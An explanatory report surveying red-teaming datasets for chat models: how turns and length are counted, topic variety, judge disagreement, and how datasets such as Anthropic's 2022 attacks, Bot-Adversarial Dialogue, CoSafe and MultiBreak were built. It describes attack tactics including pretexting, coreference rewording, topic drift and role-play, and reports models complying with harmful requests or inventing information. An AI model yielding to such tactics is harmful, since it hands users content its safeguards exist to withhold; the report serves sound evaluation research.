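# Topics, length and turn structure in red-teaming datasets for chat models

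## What a red-teaming conversation contains and how its length is counted

Red teaming, in AI, means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output to find and measure its failures. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* more formally as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often under controlled conditions and with the developers involved. Red teaming a chat model (a language model that answers people in conversation) consists mostly of talking to it. A person or a program writes messages meant to draw out harmful replies, such as abuse or help with a crime, and saves the replies. A red-teaming dataset is a collection of such conversations, or sometimes only of the user's messages, that can be replayed against another model.

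Developers use red-teaming datasets to train models and the filters around them, and to compare the safety of different models. In a well-known early example, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks on assistants built by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They asked participants to keep to a single topic per attack, an instruction that members of the public don't get. Resisting attacks on one topic at a time doesn't show that a model will also resist them in a longer conversation that changes topic. To test that, researchers need to be careful about what a conversation contains and how they count its length.

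### A harmless example

Suppose a public library runs a chat model whose one strict rule is never to give away the ending of a novel. A tester wants to find out who the murderer is in an invented detective story, *The Lamp at Harrow Point*. She asks what the book is about and gets a fair summary. She asks which characters had a motive, and the model names the nephew, the doctor and the gardener. Then she asks who the murderer is, and the model declines to answer. She replies that she is preparing a study guide and needs an outline of the last chapter. The model gives her one, which identifies the gardener as the murderer.

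That conversation has eight messages, where a message is one contribution by one speaker, and four exchanges, where an exchange is one user message plus the model's reply. The harm category, or broad class of harm, is spoilers. The intent is the tester's specific harmful goal, which here is to get the murderer's name in this one book. A tester who wanted the ending of another novel would have a different intent within the same category. The harmful request first appears in the third exchange and the harmful reply in the fourth.

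Datasets differ in which harms their categories cover and how broad each category is, so the number of categories is a poor guide to coverage unless one knows what they are. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, uses twelve, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, privacy, defamation and hate. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, sorts offensive language into four: hate speech, personal attacks, profanity and other offensive content. A politely worded recipe for a weapon does not clearly fit any of these four.

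In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from an open invitation to make the model behave badly to a single named risk with its own list of subtypes. They conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers is decided when the exercise is designed, rather than discovered while it runs. In their simulations, which held the attacking model and its method constant, attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm.

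### Who decides that an attack worked

Somebody or something has to look at the library model's last reply and call it a failure. That is the judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J that takes a reply R and the request P behind it and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. In the simplest case, with one reply per request, the attack success rate over n requests is the average:

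$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

The formula's result depends on how the judge, J, defines success. If the library model had named the doctor, incorrectly, a judge that looks only for refusals would count a success because the model answered, but a judge that checks whether the ending was spoiled would not. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges over identical replies. For the same 520 replies from one model, Llama-3, the attack success rate was 1.9% under one classifier and 7.7% under another, compared with 5.0% by a human annotator's labels. Across two models and 1,040 replies, all eight judges agreed on 928. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 replies that the annotator had counted as successes. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that one annotator is a weak reference, but the disagreement among the judges does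 not depend on the annotator's labels. They also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

A judge's errors also distort comparisons between models. If the true rate of harmful replies is a, and the judge correctly flags a share t of them and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the expected attack success rate is ta + f(1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each model, the measured rates average 60% for one and 46% for the other.

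The attack success rate usually measures the share of goals that attackers reached, regardless of how many tries each goal took. In one published comparison, one attack method scored 0.89 and another 0.31 on the same model, but the higher-scoring method drew 392 replies per request and kept the most promising, while the other drew only one. A request with a 1% chance of working on any single try will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

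### The features that separate one dataset from another

Two datasets with similar names can differ in who writes the user's messages and whether those messages respond to the model's replies. They can also differ in how many exchanges a conversation has, where the harmful request appears, how many intents the conversation covers, and whether the judge scores each reply or the whole conversation.

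People wrote the user's side in the Anthropic and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collections. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write it and a classifier to identify offensive replies. A language model that writes each user message in response to the model under test is a simulated user. In a prewritten test set, by contrast, every user message is fixed before the tested model replies.

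The same conversation can be adaptive when it is recorded and fixed when it is reused. The library tester brought up her study guide because the model had refused. If someone replays her four messages against a model that names the gardener at the third exchange, the fourth message no longer makes much sense. *NRT-Bench* (2026), which tests models acting as control-room operators, acknowledges the trade-off in reusing messages this way. An attacking agent wrote each message in light of how the previous turn had gone, and the benchmark replays those messages unchanged against every model. Differences in outcome therefore come from the models and their defences, not from the attacker. However, the result does not estimate how badly a given model would do against an attacker adapting to that model.

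Fixed tests also become outdated. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, found that models released within a year of one fixed test had nearly perfect scores on it, while a method that learned from the tested model's replies still found failures. Only one of their three tasks involved harmful requests, and the others tested consistency and memory, so there is less evidence that red-teaming sets in particular become outdated.

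The harmful request can come at any point in the conversation. In the library example it comes third, after two innocent questions. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), whose conversations each concern an image, has a format in which the user states a harmful aim in the opening message and then asks two ordinary-looking questions that still serve it. Each such dialogue is paired with another that has the same two follow-ups but opens with a message about safety precautions, and there the model should answer. Only a model that takes the opening into account can handle both cases correctly. *SafeMT* (2025) places the same harmful query in dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns.

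The unit that the judge scores also varies. Some studies label every reply, which lets them compute a safe-response rate, the share of replies judged safe at a given point, say the fourth exchange, across many conversations. Others give the whole conversation one verdict. Ganguli and colleagues asked the attackers to rate their own success from 0 to 4 at the end. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests AI companions, uses a language model to mark the entire dialogue safe or unsafe. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) combines the two approaches by scoring each reply from 1 to 5 and taking the worst score for the conversation. If the library tester had added a thank-you and received a polite "you're welcome", a judge looking only at the final reply would have missed the spoiler.

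A conversation scored by its worst reply has more chances to fail the longer it is. Suppose every reply has an independent 5% chance of being harmful and one harmful reply is enough to fail the conversation. A conversation of n exchanges then fails with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one exchange, 30% for seven and 93% for fifty-one. The real figures will differ because each reply depends on what came before. Still, an attack success rate that rises with length is not in itself evidence that long conversations make a model more likely to give a harmful reply. The safe-response rate at each exchange is better evidence because it does not combine the chances of harm across replies.

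### Three things called topic variety

Topic variety could mean that a dataset covers many topics, that a single conversation changes subject, or that a single conversation pursues several harmful intents. A dataset can cover many topics even if each conversation in it keeps to a single subject and a single harmful intent.

Anthropic's 2022 collection was designed to keep each attack to one topic. Workers held five dialogues in a row, typically on five different topics. *AILuminate* spreads its prompts over twelve categories, but each test is one prompt and one reply, so the subject cannot change within a test. Ghosh and colleagues note that the benchmark's first version leaves out hazards that emerge through extended dialogue.

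A conversation can change subject without adding a second harmful goal. *SafeDialBench* (2025) describes an attack with a single intent that starts with sport, moves to the nature of competition, then to aggression during matches, and ends with a request to justify serious violence. In the library example, the equivalent conversation would start with the weather at the seaside, move to lighthouses and end with *The Lamp at Harrow Point*.

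A conversation would have several intents if the tester, after learning who the murderer is, also tried to get something else the library forbids, such as the list of books her neighbour has borrowed. Some dialogues in *SafeMT* come close, because one of its techniques inserts randomly chosen harmful questions and answers that may be unrelated to the query being tested. But these serve as background, and each dialogue still centres on one harmful query.

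The number of category labels does not determine the number of intents. For *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), human raters read 2,177 dialogues message by message and assigned one or more of 37 categories wherever they saw an attack. A request for the neighbour's borrowing record in order to blackmail him could reasonably receive two labels, even though it has one goal.

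In this report, a single-topic dialogue keeps to one subject, and normally one intent, throughout. A multi-topic dialogue changes subject at least once, however many of the subjects are harmful. The dialogue that drifts from sport to violence is therefore multi-topic but has a single intent.

### Why "turns" mislead

Most papers measure the length of a conversation in turns, but they don't all define a turn the same way. Huang and colleagues count a user input and the reply to it as one turn. Ganguli and colleagues do the same in practice. They asked workers for four turns and showed them new replies from the model after each one, which makes four exchanges, or eight messages. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a study of the data used to train chat models, counts each message as a turn. Its "4-turn" conversation is a question, an answer, a follow-up and a second answer, which is half as long as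 a four-turn conversation in Ganguli and colleagues' dataset.

In Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a turn is one message. Xu and colleagues describe 14-turn conversations in which the human speaks first, and they report 78,874 utterances over 5,784 dialogues, an average of 13.6 messages or about 6.8 exchanges. Their counts for the individual chatbots add up to 38,904 replies, or about 6.7 per dialogue, which is consistent with that average. Fourteen turns are therefore seven exchanges, though some conversations may have ended early. Perez and colleagues also count each message as a turn, stating that their dialogues run to 16 turns, eight per speaker.

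Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measure position by depth. The opening prompt is at depth 0, the model's replies are at odd depths, and the simulated user's later messages are at even depths. A conversation that ends at an odd depth d contains (d + 1)/2 replies, which gives 6 at depth 11 and 51 at depth 101. They also call these conversations 11 and 101 turns long, and contrast them with existing benchmarks of "three to ten turns". The 101-turn conversations are much longer than those benchmarks either way, but if the benchmarks count exchanges, they are about five times as long as the longest benchmark conversations, rather than the ten times that the raw numbers suggest.

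When a conversation includes tool use, it may be impossible to work out the number of user messages from the total number of turns. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026), for example, counts user messages, assistant replies and the model's calls to outside software all as turns.

Even in the right unit, a stated length may be a request, a maximum or an average. Anthropic's figure of four was a request, and most of the conversations ran from one to four. Perez and colleagues' figure of sixteen was a maximum, and a quarter of their dialogues ended early. An average can hide many short dialogues, so *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports the spread. In its own test set, the average is 6.34 turns and just under half of the dialogues reach seven.

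| Source | Length as stated | What the count covers | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | single-turn | one prompt and its reply | 1 |
| *Fixing It in Post* | 4-turn | messages | 2 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | four turns, as requested | exchanges | 4 |
| Xu and colleagues | 14 turns | messages | 7 (average 6.8) |
| Perez and colleagues | up to 16 turns | messages | up to 8 |
| Salmani and Lewis | depth 11 | messages after the opening prompt | 6 |
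| Salmani and Lewis | depth 101 | messages after the opening prompt | 51 |

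## Conversations written by crowdworkers

The datasets that led up to Anthropic's came from Facebook AI Research, where the first attacks were on a filter rather than a chat model. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) wanted a classifier that would catch offensive messages even when senders tried to evade it. They recruited crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to try to get offensive messages past the classifier.

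### Adding one offensive line

"Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety" trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then asked crowdworkers to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked safe. It retrained the classifier on those messages and had the workers try again. A message counted as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Workers could earn up to five points per task, with two tries for each point, and their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

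Those three rounds produced 3,000 standalone messages. For a fourth round, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a friendly chat between two other people and asked them to continue it with an offensive reply. The average score went back up to 2.89, even though the classifier had been trained on all the earlier rounds. Context made the workers' task easier because a reply could be offensive without containing any offensive words. For example, after one speaker mentioned a love of reading, a worker answered that reading the menu doesn't count. The replies averaged 37 characters, down from 46 in the round before.

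Context helped the classifier too. The best version had an F1 score of 66.4 out of 100 when it could see the preceding conversation and 59.0 when it could not. F1 is higher when a classifier catches more offensive messages and lower when it raises more false alarms. This was good early evidence that testing single messages is not enough. But none of the 3,000 examples from the fourth round contains an attack that develops over time. Each is a chat that other people had held for another purpose, with one hostile line added at the end, and no model replies to that line.

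To get more variety, the researchers also gave workers a subject half of the time in the standalone rounds, from a list of 1,365 that included commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. The task affected which harms came up. When workers only had to write something offensive, 60% of a sample of 100 messages were bullying and 16% were aimed at protected groups. When they had to beat the classifier, bullying fell to 28% and messages aimed at protected groups rose to 25%.

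### Provoking the chatbot

Xu and colleagues, in the same laboratory, built the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection by having crowdworkers talk with chatbots. Each worker tried to get a chatbot to say something unsafe while keeping the conversation natural. The worker labelled each reply safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, estimated how many people would agree: almost nobody, under 10%, under half or more than half. Three other people then checked the labels.

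The chatbot gave at least one offensive reply in 79% of the 5,784 conversations. The workers wrote about two-thirds of the offensive messages. The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages but to only 12.9% of safe ones. Hate speech and the catch-all "other" type, which contains no swearing or slurs at individuals, were more common than personal attacks and profanity. Xu and colleagues suggest that workers preferred the first two types because people can express them implicitly. A chatbot can fail this kind of test just by agreeing with an offensive message, as the unprotected chatbot did when one worker called old people gross.

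The task description does not require workers to keep to one subject, and at least some of them changed it. In one example from the test set, a worker drops a conversation about football with "Nevermind that" and asks what the chatbot thinks of less competent people. The chatbots also changed the subject. Two of the models had learned to answer offensive messages by proposing a random safe topic, such as Piccadilly Circus, and these two wrote 37% of all the chatbot replies in the collection. Many of the conversations therefore probably cover more than one topic, though often because the chatbot changed the subject after an offensive message. The worker could ignore the proposed topic and continue with the old one.

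Deciding whether a message was offensive rarely required much of the conversation. A classifier given only the message had an F1 score of 76.6, compared with 80.6 for one given the last four messages and 80.4 for one given the last six. Two exchanges were enough to label an insult or agreement with one, but there is less reason to think they would be enough to label a harm that someone builds up gradually.

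Both datasets are still in use. In *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and the fourth-round data from *Build it Break it Fix it* into seven languages for a competition in detecting unsafe replies. The competition defined unsafe replies by seven hazards, including indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation. The original workers had labelled messages only for offensiveness, so a detector trained on their labels learns a narrower definition of harm than the competition's.

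### Anthropic's instructions

In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, workers again attacked a chatbot directly, but the dataset was much larger and covered more kinds of harm. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 workers in the United States, 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and collected 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. They asked workers to make the assistant "behave badly, to get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They gave workers a short list of example topics, which workers could ignore, and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep each attack to a single topic.

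Before starting, the worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. For the library model in the earlier example, this might be "Pretend to be writing a study guide to find out who the murderer is". Conversations usually ran no longer than the requested four exchanges. Workers did them in sets of five and typically changed topic for each one, so nearly all of the planned variety was between conversations rather than within them.

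In each exchange, the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one, which gave the worker two chances to get a harmful reply. Ganguli and colleagues used these choices to train a second model to score harmlessness. They deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so the scores reflect the workers' own interpretations of the word.

Workers did not know which of 12 assistants they were talking to. There were four types, each in three sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The largest "prompted" assistant, a language model shown 14 example conversations with a well-behaved assistant, received 17,739 attacks, or 46% of the total, because the researchers needed its replies to train the scoring model. By the workers' own ratings, prompted assistants were no harder to attack than plain language models, so almost half of the dataset consists of attacks on a fairly easy target.

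### One score per reply, one score released

The scoring model gives each of the assistant's replies a number, taking into account everything said before it. Lower numbers mean more harm. Ganguli and colleagues used the lowest number as the score for the whole conversation. If the library model's four replies had scored 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and −2.0, the conversation's score would be −2.0. They also tried the average, which made no significant difference to their results. Because the score depends on the worst reply, longer conversations have more chances to get a low one.

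The public dataset contains the full text of each conversation, the worker's plan and the worker's rating of success from 0 to 4. Anthropic scored every reply for harmlessness but released only the lowest score in each conversation, and it did not release the scoring model. This makes the dataset less useful for studying conversation length, because researchers have to judge the replies again to find out at which exchange an assistant failed or whether it recovered.

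The main finding was that assistants trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce replies that people rate highly, became harder to attack as they grew larger. The other types of model showed no such trend. The attacks were short and had one topic each, so they do not show whether larger models were also harder to attack in conversations that were longer or changed topic.

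Some conversations in the dataset stay on one topic but escalate over a few exchanges towards a single goal. In two published examples, the assistant goes along with a harmful enquiry at first, then hesitates or refuses as the requests get worse. In one, it invents information before refusing.

### What the attacks covered

To find out what the workers had asked for, Ganguli and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 attacks, half on the largest prompted assistant and half on the largest one trained with human feedback. Three reviewers read each conversation and could each attach up to two of 20 topic tags. The five commonest were:

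- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

Attacks seeking non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. The less common tags included child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse. Workers could choose their own subjects, and the instructions encouraged them to stay within what they could tolerate. This was a sensible protection, but it may also explain why some of the most upsetting topics rarely came up.

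Reviewers also often used the tag "Other". Ganguli and colleagues took this as a sign that no fixed list of harms is likely to be complete, and suggested combining such a list with open-ended attacks.

Less than 3% of the dataset is tagged. Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, found only 742 tagged conversations in the public files, so they used a clustering program to sort all 38,961 conversations into 38 clusters by text similarity. The table gives the eight largest clusters and a selection of the smaller ones, with descriptions adapted from their labels and keywords.

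| Cluster | Conversations | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Racist language | 3,484 | 8.9% |
| Theft | 3,135 | 8.0% |
| Sexual content | 2,877 | 7.4% |
| Talk with or about the AI, no harm label | 2,463 | 6.3% |
| Requests for personal information | 1,713 | 4.4% |
| Making and smuggling drugs | 1,601 | 4.1% |
| Violence | 1,469 | 3.8% |
| Bombs | 838 | 2.2% |
| Hacking | 626 | 1.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 311 | 0.8% |
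| Covid-19 misinformation | 266 | 0.7% |
| Kidnapping | 166 | 0.4% |
| In no cluster | 11,365 | 29.2% |

The clusters differ somewhat from the tags. For instance, theft is the second-largest cluster, but property crime is not among the five most common tags. This is probably partly because reviewers could tag a question about stealing a car as unethical behaviour, while the program groups conversations that use similar words. The tagged sample also covers only two of the 12 assistants.

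The program put each conversation into at most one cluster. Harandizadeh and colleagues note that this fits the instruction to keep to one topic. However, it also means they cannot use their analysis to check whether workers followed that instruction. Some of the 29% of conversations outside any cluster may have moved between subjects. They may also have been about unusual subjects, since the program excluded any group with fewer than 150 conversations.

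Estimates of how many attacks cover the same subject can also differ a lot. Ganguli and colleagues found a group of 916 attacks seeking personal data such as addresses and identity numbers, compared with 1,713 in the later analysis. The assistants made up some of the addresses they gave. Others were harder to check, so the researchers filtered out anything that looked like personal data before releasing the files.

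The same repository also holds separate preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited that data and criticised its quality and its concept of harmlessness. Those criticisms do not necessarily apply to the attack conversations.

### What nobody tried

Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs, although the assistants' training data included computer code. Workers did ask about computer crime, as the hacking cluster shows. The researchers say they could have told workers that requests for harmful programs counted as attacks, but held back to encourage creativity.

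The released attacks also included no role-play. Anthropic's staff had found that the assistant trained with human feedback would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character. The omission of role-play is significant because a list of topics would not have revealed it. Workers had asked for plenty of offensive language, so that topic would have looked well covered.

### Fifty people wrote most of it

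About 50 of the workers wrote about 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 conversations each (about 125 sets of five). The other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30 conversations. The dataset's range of subjects and tactics therefore depends heavily on what a few dozen people thought of, and on how long they could keep coming up with new ideas.

Some crowdworkers stopped making an effort. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per set of five conversations, so working faster raised their hourly pay. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers reused a template, asking for an insulting term for a group that starts with a particular letter and changing the group and letter each time. Using a clustering program, they identified 172 conversations of roughly this type. Each follows the instruction to stay on one topic but adds almost nothing to the dataset.

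The workers were also unrepresentative of the public. Of the 115 who answered a survey, 94 described themselves as white and none was between 18 and 24. Ganguli and colleagues adjusted their comparisons of models for differences in individual workers' skill, and the main results held. That supports the comparisons, but the dataset still lacks attacks that other people might have tried and these workers didn't.

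### How far raters agreed

A worker who has just spent ten minutes attacking an assistant may not be the best judge of whether it worked. The three reviewers of each sampled conversation therefore gave their own ratings of its success. To measure agreement, Ganguli and colleagues used a statistic called Fleiss's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is the share of pairs of raters who agree, and P_e is the share who would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

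Kappa was 0.32 for the attacker and the three reviewers on the full scale from 0 to 4. It was low partly because kappa treats the difference between a 3 and a 4 the same as the difference between a 0 and a 4. When the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as success and the rest as failure, kappa rose to 0.49. Also leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55, the highest figure they obtained. They describe the overall agreement as poor to fair.

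Across the whole dataset, workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successes. If the reviewers judged the same share successful, two of them would agree by chance 54.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). A kappa of 0.55 would then mean that they agreed about 80% of the time, and 0.49 would mean about 77%. Two people answering a yes-or-no question about the same short conversation would therefore disagree about one time in five.

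Small differences in success between topics or models therefore deserve some caution, especially in the tagged sample. Labelling shorter pieces does not seem to solve the problem. When Xu and colleagues had workers mark individual messages as offensive or safe, agreement on a similar scale was 0.53, and 0.41 when workers also had to identify the type of offence.

### Disagreement as the subject

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, studied disagreement between raters, which is a nuisance in most of this work. They took conversations from an existing collection of about 8,000, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and had far more people than usual rate each one. One set has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from a pool of 173 raters in India and the United States. The other has 350 conversations, each rated by all 123 raters in a second, American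 group. The researchers recruited this group to balance age, gender and ethnicity, and later excluded 19 of its members for careless work.

The conversations have a maximum of five turns, but it is unclear what counts as a turn. The original collection has about 48,000 turns in 8,000 conversations, an average of six, which is above that maximum. Most likely, the maximum refers to exchanges of two messages and the total refers to single messages. The conversations would then average three exchanges and never exceed five, which would make them about as short as Anthropic's.

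Experts labelled the conversations in the smaller set by subject. Nearly 22% were about race, 14% about politics and 10% about gender, with misinformation and medical subjects at 7% each. Race is also prominent in Anthropic's dataset, but theft, drugs and bombs are not among the leading subjects here. The experts considered more than 40% of the conversations benign, mostly banter, even though their writers were trying to cause trouble.

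Raters saw the whole conversation but judged only the chatbot's last reply. In the smaller set, they answered 16 questions about that reply, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches, and a single "yes" meant it was labelled unsafe. The label can therefore miss harmful things the chatbot said earlier.

The majority of raters disagreed with a safety expert on 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert called the reply unsafe and the majority called it safe in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. An attack success rate computed from the experts' labels would therefore be 26 percentage points higher than one computed from the majority's. Aroyo and colleagues accept that some disagreement comes from error or a badly designed task, and that more work is needed to separate this from sincere differences of opinion.

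### Was one topic per conversation a good idea?

Ganguli and colleagues do not give a reason for asking workers to keep to one topic, so any rationale is an inference from how they used the data. They say the written plan was meant to encourage workers to follow the instructions. They also ran their scoring model on the plans to check whether some workers had more harmful aims than others, and found that this did not change the main results.

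The best argument for limiting each conversation to one goal is probably that it makes the success rating meaningful. Suppose the library tester tries to get both the murderer's name and her neighbour's borrowing record in one conversation, and gets only the name. She might give herself a 2 out of 4, but so might a tester who wanted only the name and got a strong hint. With one goal per conversation, a 2 at least means partial success at that goal.

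Giving each worker a single goal also makes attempts easier to compare. A worker with two goals has two ways to succeed, so a model that happened to face more of these workers would look weaker than it was. Single goals also make the data easier to sort, which helped Harandizadeh and colleagues, whose program had to assign each conversation one subject.

None of this makes the instruction necessary. Xu and colleagues labelled every reply, so they could let a conversation change subject freely and still know where the chatbot failed. Anthropic also had a score for every reply, and its reviewers could give each conversation two tags, which would have been enough for many conversations that changed subject once.

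The drawback is that we can learn little from the dataset about what happens when the subject changes. We cannot use it to find out whether a model is more careful with a request after refusing an unrelated one, or less careful after an hour of pleasant talk about gardening. Workers who followed the instruction would also have avoided any attack that starts on one subject and moves to another. This may not have mattered much for training a scoring model on pairs of replies, which was one of the dataset's main purposes, but it matters more to anyone who uses the same conversations to judge how robust a model is.

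Just dropping the instruction would not have been enough, because a four-exchange conversation that changes subject halfway has only two exchanges on each subject, which leaves little time to build up to anything. Longer conversations would have cost more, and the workers' pay already came to at least $60,000.

Workers were already covering several topics in each set of five conversations. If the assistant had kept the earlier conversations in context instead of starting afresh each time, the same work could in principle have produced multi-topic dialogues of about 20 exchanges. A separate plan and rating for each topic would have kept the labels just as clear. The obstacle may have been technical, since Ganguli and colleagues mention elsewhere that their models could take in only a limited amount of text at once.

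## Prewritten multi-turn test sets

Anthropic paid its crowdworkers $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. For *CoSafe*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) spent about $400 to have GPT-4 write 1,400 conversations, or about 29 cents each. Most multi-turn test sets since then have used language models to write at least some of the text.

Conversations in these sets are longer than the single prompts of earlier benchmarks, but not much longer than Anthropic's. CoSafe has three exchanges per conversation, one fewer than Anthropic requested, and only one of the seven sets compared here goes beyond ten exchanges. The bigger difference is that in most of the newer sets, someone has planned the early messages to lead up to a harmful request.

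### Stretching one question into a conversation

The easiest way to make a longer test is to build a conversation around a single harmful request. Yu and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, a question-and-answer dataset for safety research, and had GPT-4 write a lead-up to each. GPT-4 also reworded each request to refer back to something mentioned earlier (coreference). In the library example, the tester would discuss *The Lamp at Harrow Point* and its suspects for two exchanges, then ask "Which of them did it?" The question contains neither the book's title nor the word "murderer", so a filter that reads only the latest message has little information to judge it by.

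CoSafe adds new lead-up turns to questions from BeaverTails, which sampled from Anthropic's 2022 attacks. Some of CoSafe's questions therefore probably originated with the few dozen prolific crowdworkers who wrote many of those attacks.

Rewording can also change the question. Yu and colleagues checked 50 conversations and found three in which the final request had drifted from the original meaning or become less aggressive. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. If a model answers a drifted question harmlessly, the test wrongly counts the answer as resistance to the original attack.

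*SafeMT* applies the same idea to questions about images. The researchers collected 2,000 harmful queries, each with a picture, and used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to write four dialogues for each query, with two, four, six and eight exchanges. The resulting 8,000 dialogues and the 2,000 original queries make up the 10,000 samples the paper reports. The researchers edited out any refusals the models wrote for the assistant.

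Reviewers then checked 200 dialogues of each length and judged 84.6% of them both reasonable and still risky. If that rate holds for the whole set, more than 1,200 dialogues fail at least one of those criteria. For example, one dialogue in the paper is labeled "malware", but it starts with trends in cybersecurity and ends with a request for responsible ways to trace an attack to its source, which is ordinary defensive work.

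STEER, the dataset in *SaFeR-Steer*, also pairs text with images. Four of the five parts of its test set are single-question benchmarks that a language model expanded into conversations, and the fifth is new. The generator produced about 10,700 candidates, and scoring and filtering reduced them to 3,227. About nine in ten of those have at least five exchanges.

The researchers also asked three annotators whether each of 100 test dialogues looked like a plausible real conversation, and report 92% agreement. Their formula counts a dialogue whenever all three gave the same answer, including when all three said it was implausible. The 92% therefore measures how often the annotators agreed and doesn't show how many of the dialogues were realistic.

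### Templates and trained attackers

RedQueen, a 2024 dataset by Jiang and colleagues, uses templates to turn harmful questions into multi-turn dialogues. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 1,400 harmful intents placed in each of 40 templates, which makes 56,000 dialogues. *SafeDialBench* gives RedQueen's size as 5,539. The two figures may refer to different parts or releases of the dataset. The larger figure is a poor measure of variety, since every intent appears 40 times and every template 1,400 times.

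Song and colleagues wanted a large set with less repetition. They pooled intents and conversations from nine single-prompt and five multi-turn datasets, including CoSafe, RedQueen and *SafeDialBench*, and removed near-duplicates. They then trained language models to write new attacks in a repeating cycle:

1. A generator takes one intent and writes two to six user messages, with the number drawn at random.
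2. Several target models reply, and several judges decide whether each attack worked.
3. Attacks that work on most combinations of model and judge enter the dataset.
4. A second language model rewrites attacks that work on some combinations and not others, and the researchers keep those that improve enough.
5. The generator trains on the successes and tries again on the intents that remain.

The resulting set contains 10,389 conversations for 2,665 intents, about four each. Song and colleagues found higher attack success rates with it than with the older sets in most of their comparisons. Part of that difference comes from selection, because conversations were included for having already succeeded as attacks. Two of the judges used to select them, Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini, are also the judges in the final comparison. If one of them misclassified a harmless reply as harmful during construction,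 it might well do so again.

MultiBreak also overlaps with earlier test sets, so a model that does badly on both CoSafe and MultiBreak may be failing on some of the same intents.

### People writing against live models

Two of the sets began as real conversations between people and models. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to attack four versions of Llama 3, each with a different defence. (A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent.) The attackers tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard list used to test models. Up to three people could attempt each behaviour, each starting from scratch with a 30-minute limit. A success counted only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o confirmed it.

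The released dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, contains 2,912 user messages in 537 conversations, an average of 5.4 per conversation. About 8% of the successful HarmBench attacks needed only one message, while Song and colleagues list a maximum of 34.

Li and colleagues say they removed many behaviours related to biological, chemical and computer security from the public version, for legal and safety reasons. The reported success rates imply around 700 successful conversations, including those from a separate biosecurity experiment, so they seem to have held back about a quarter. They also deleted every model reply, which was responsible but leaves users with only one side of each conversation.

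*SafeDialBench* has 4,053 dialogues, 2,037 in English and 2,016 in Chinese, with three to ten exchanges each. Annotators wrote the user's messages while GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM replied. Each annotator started with a scenario (such as travel or healthcare), a harm category and one of seven attack strategies. They continued until the dialogue was long enough, or until the attack had clearly worked or failed.

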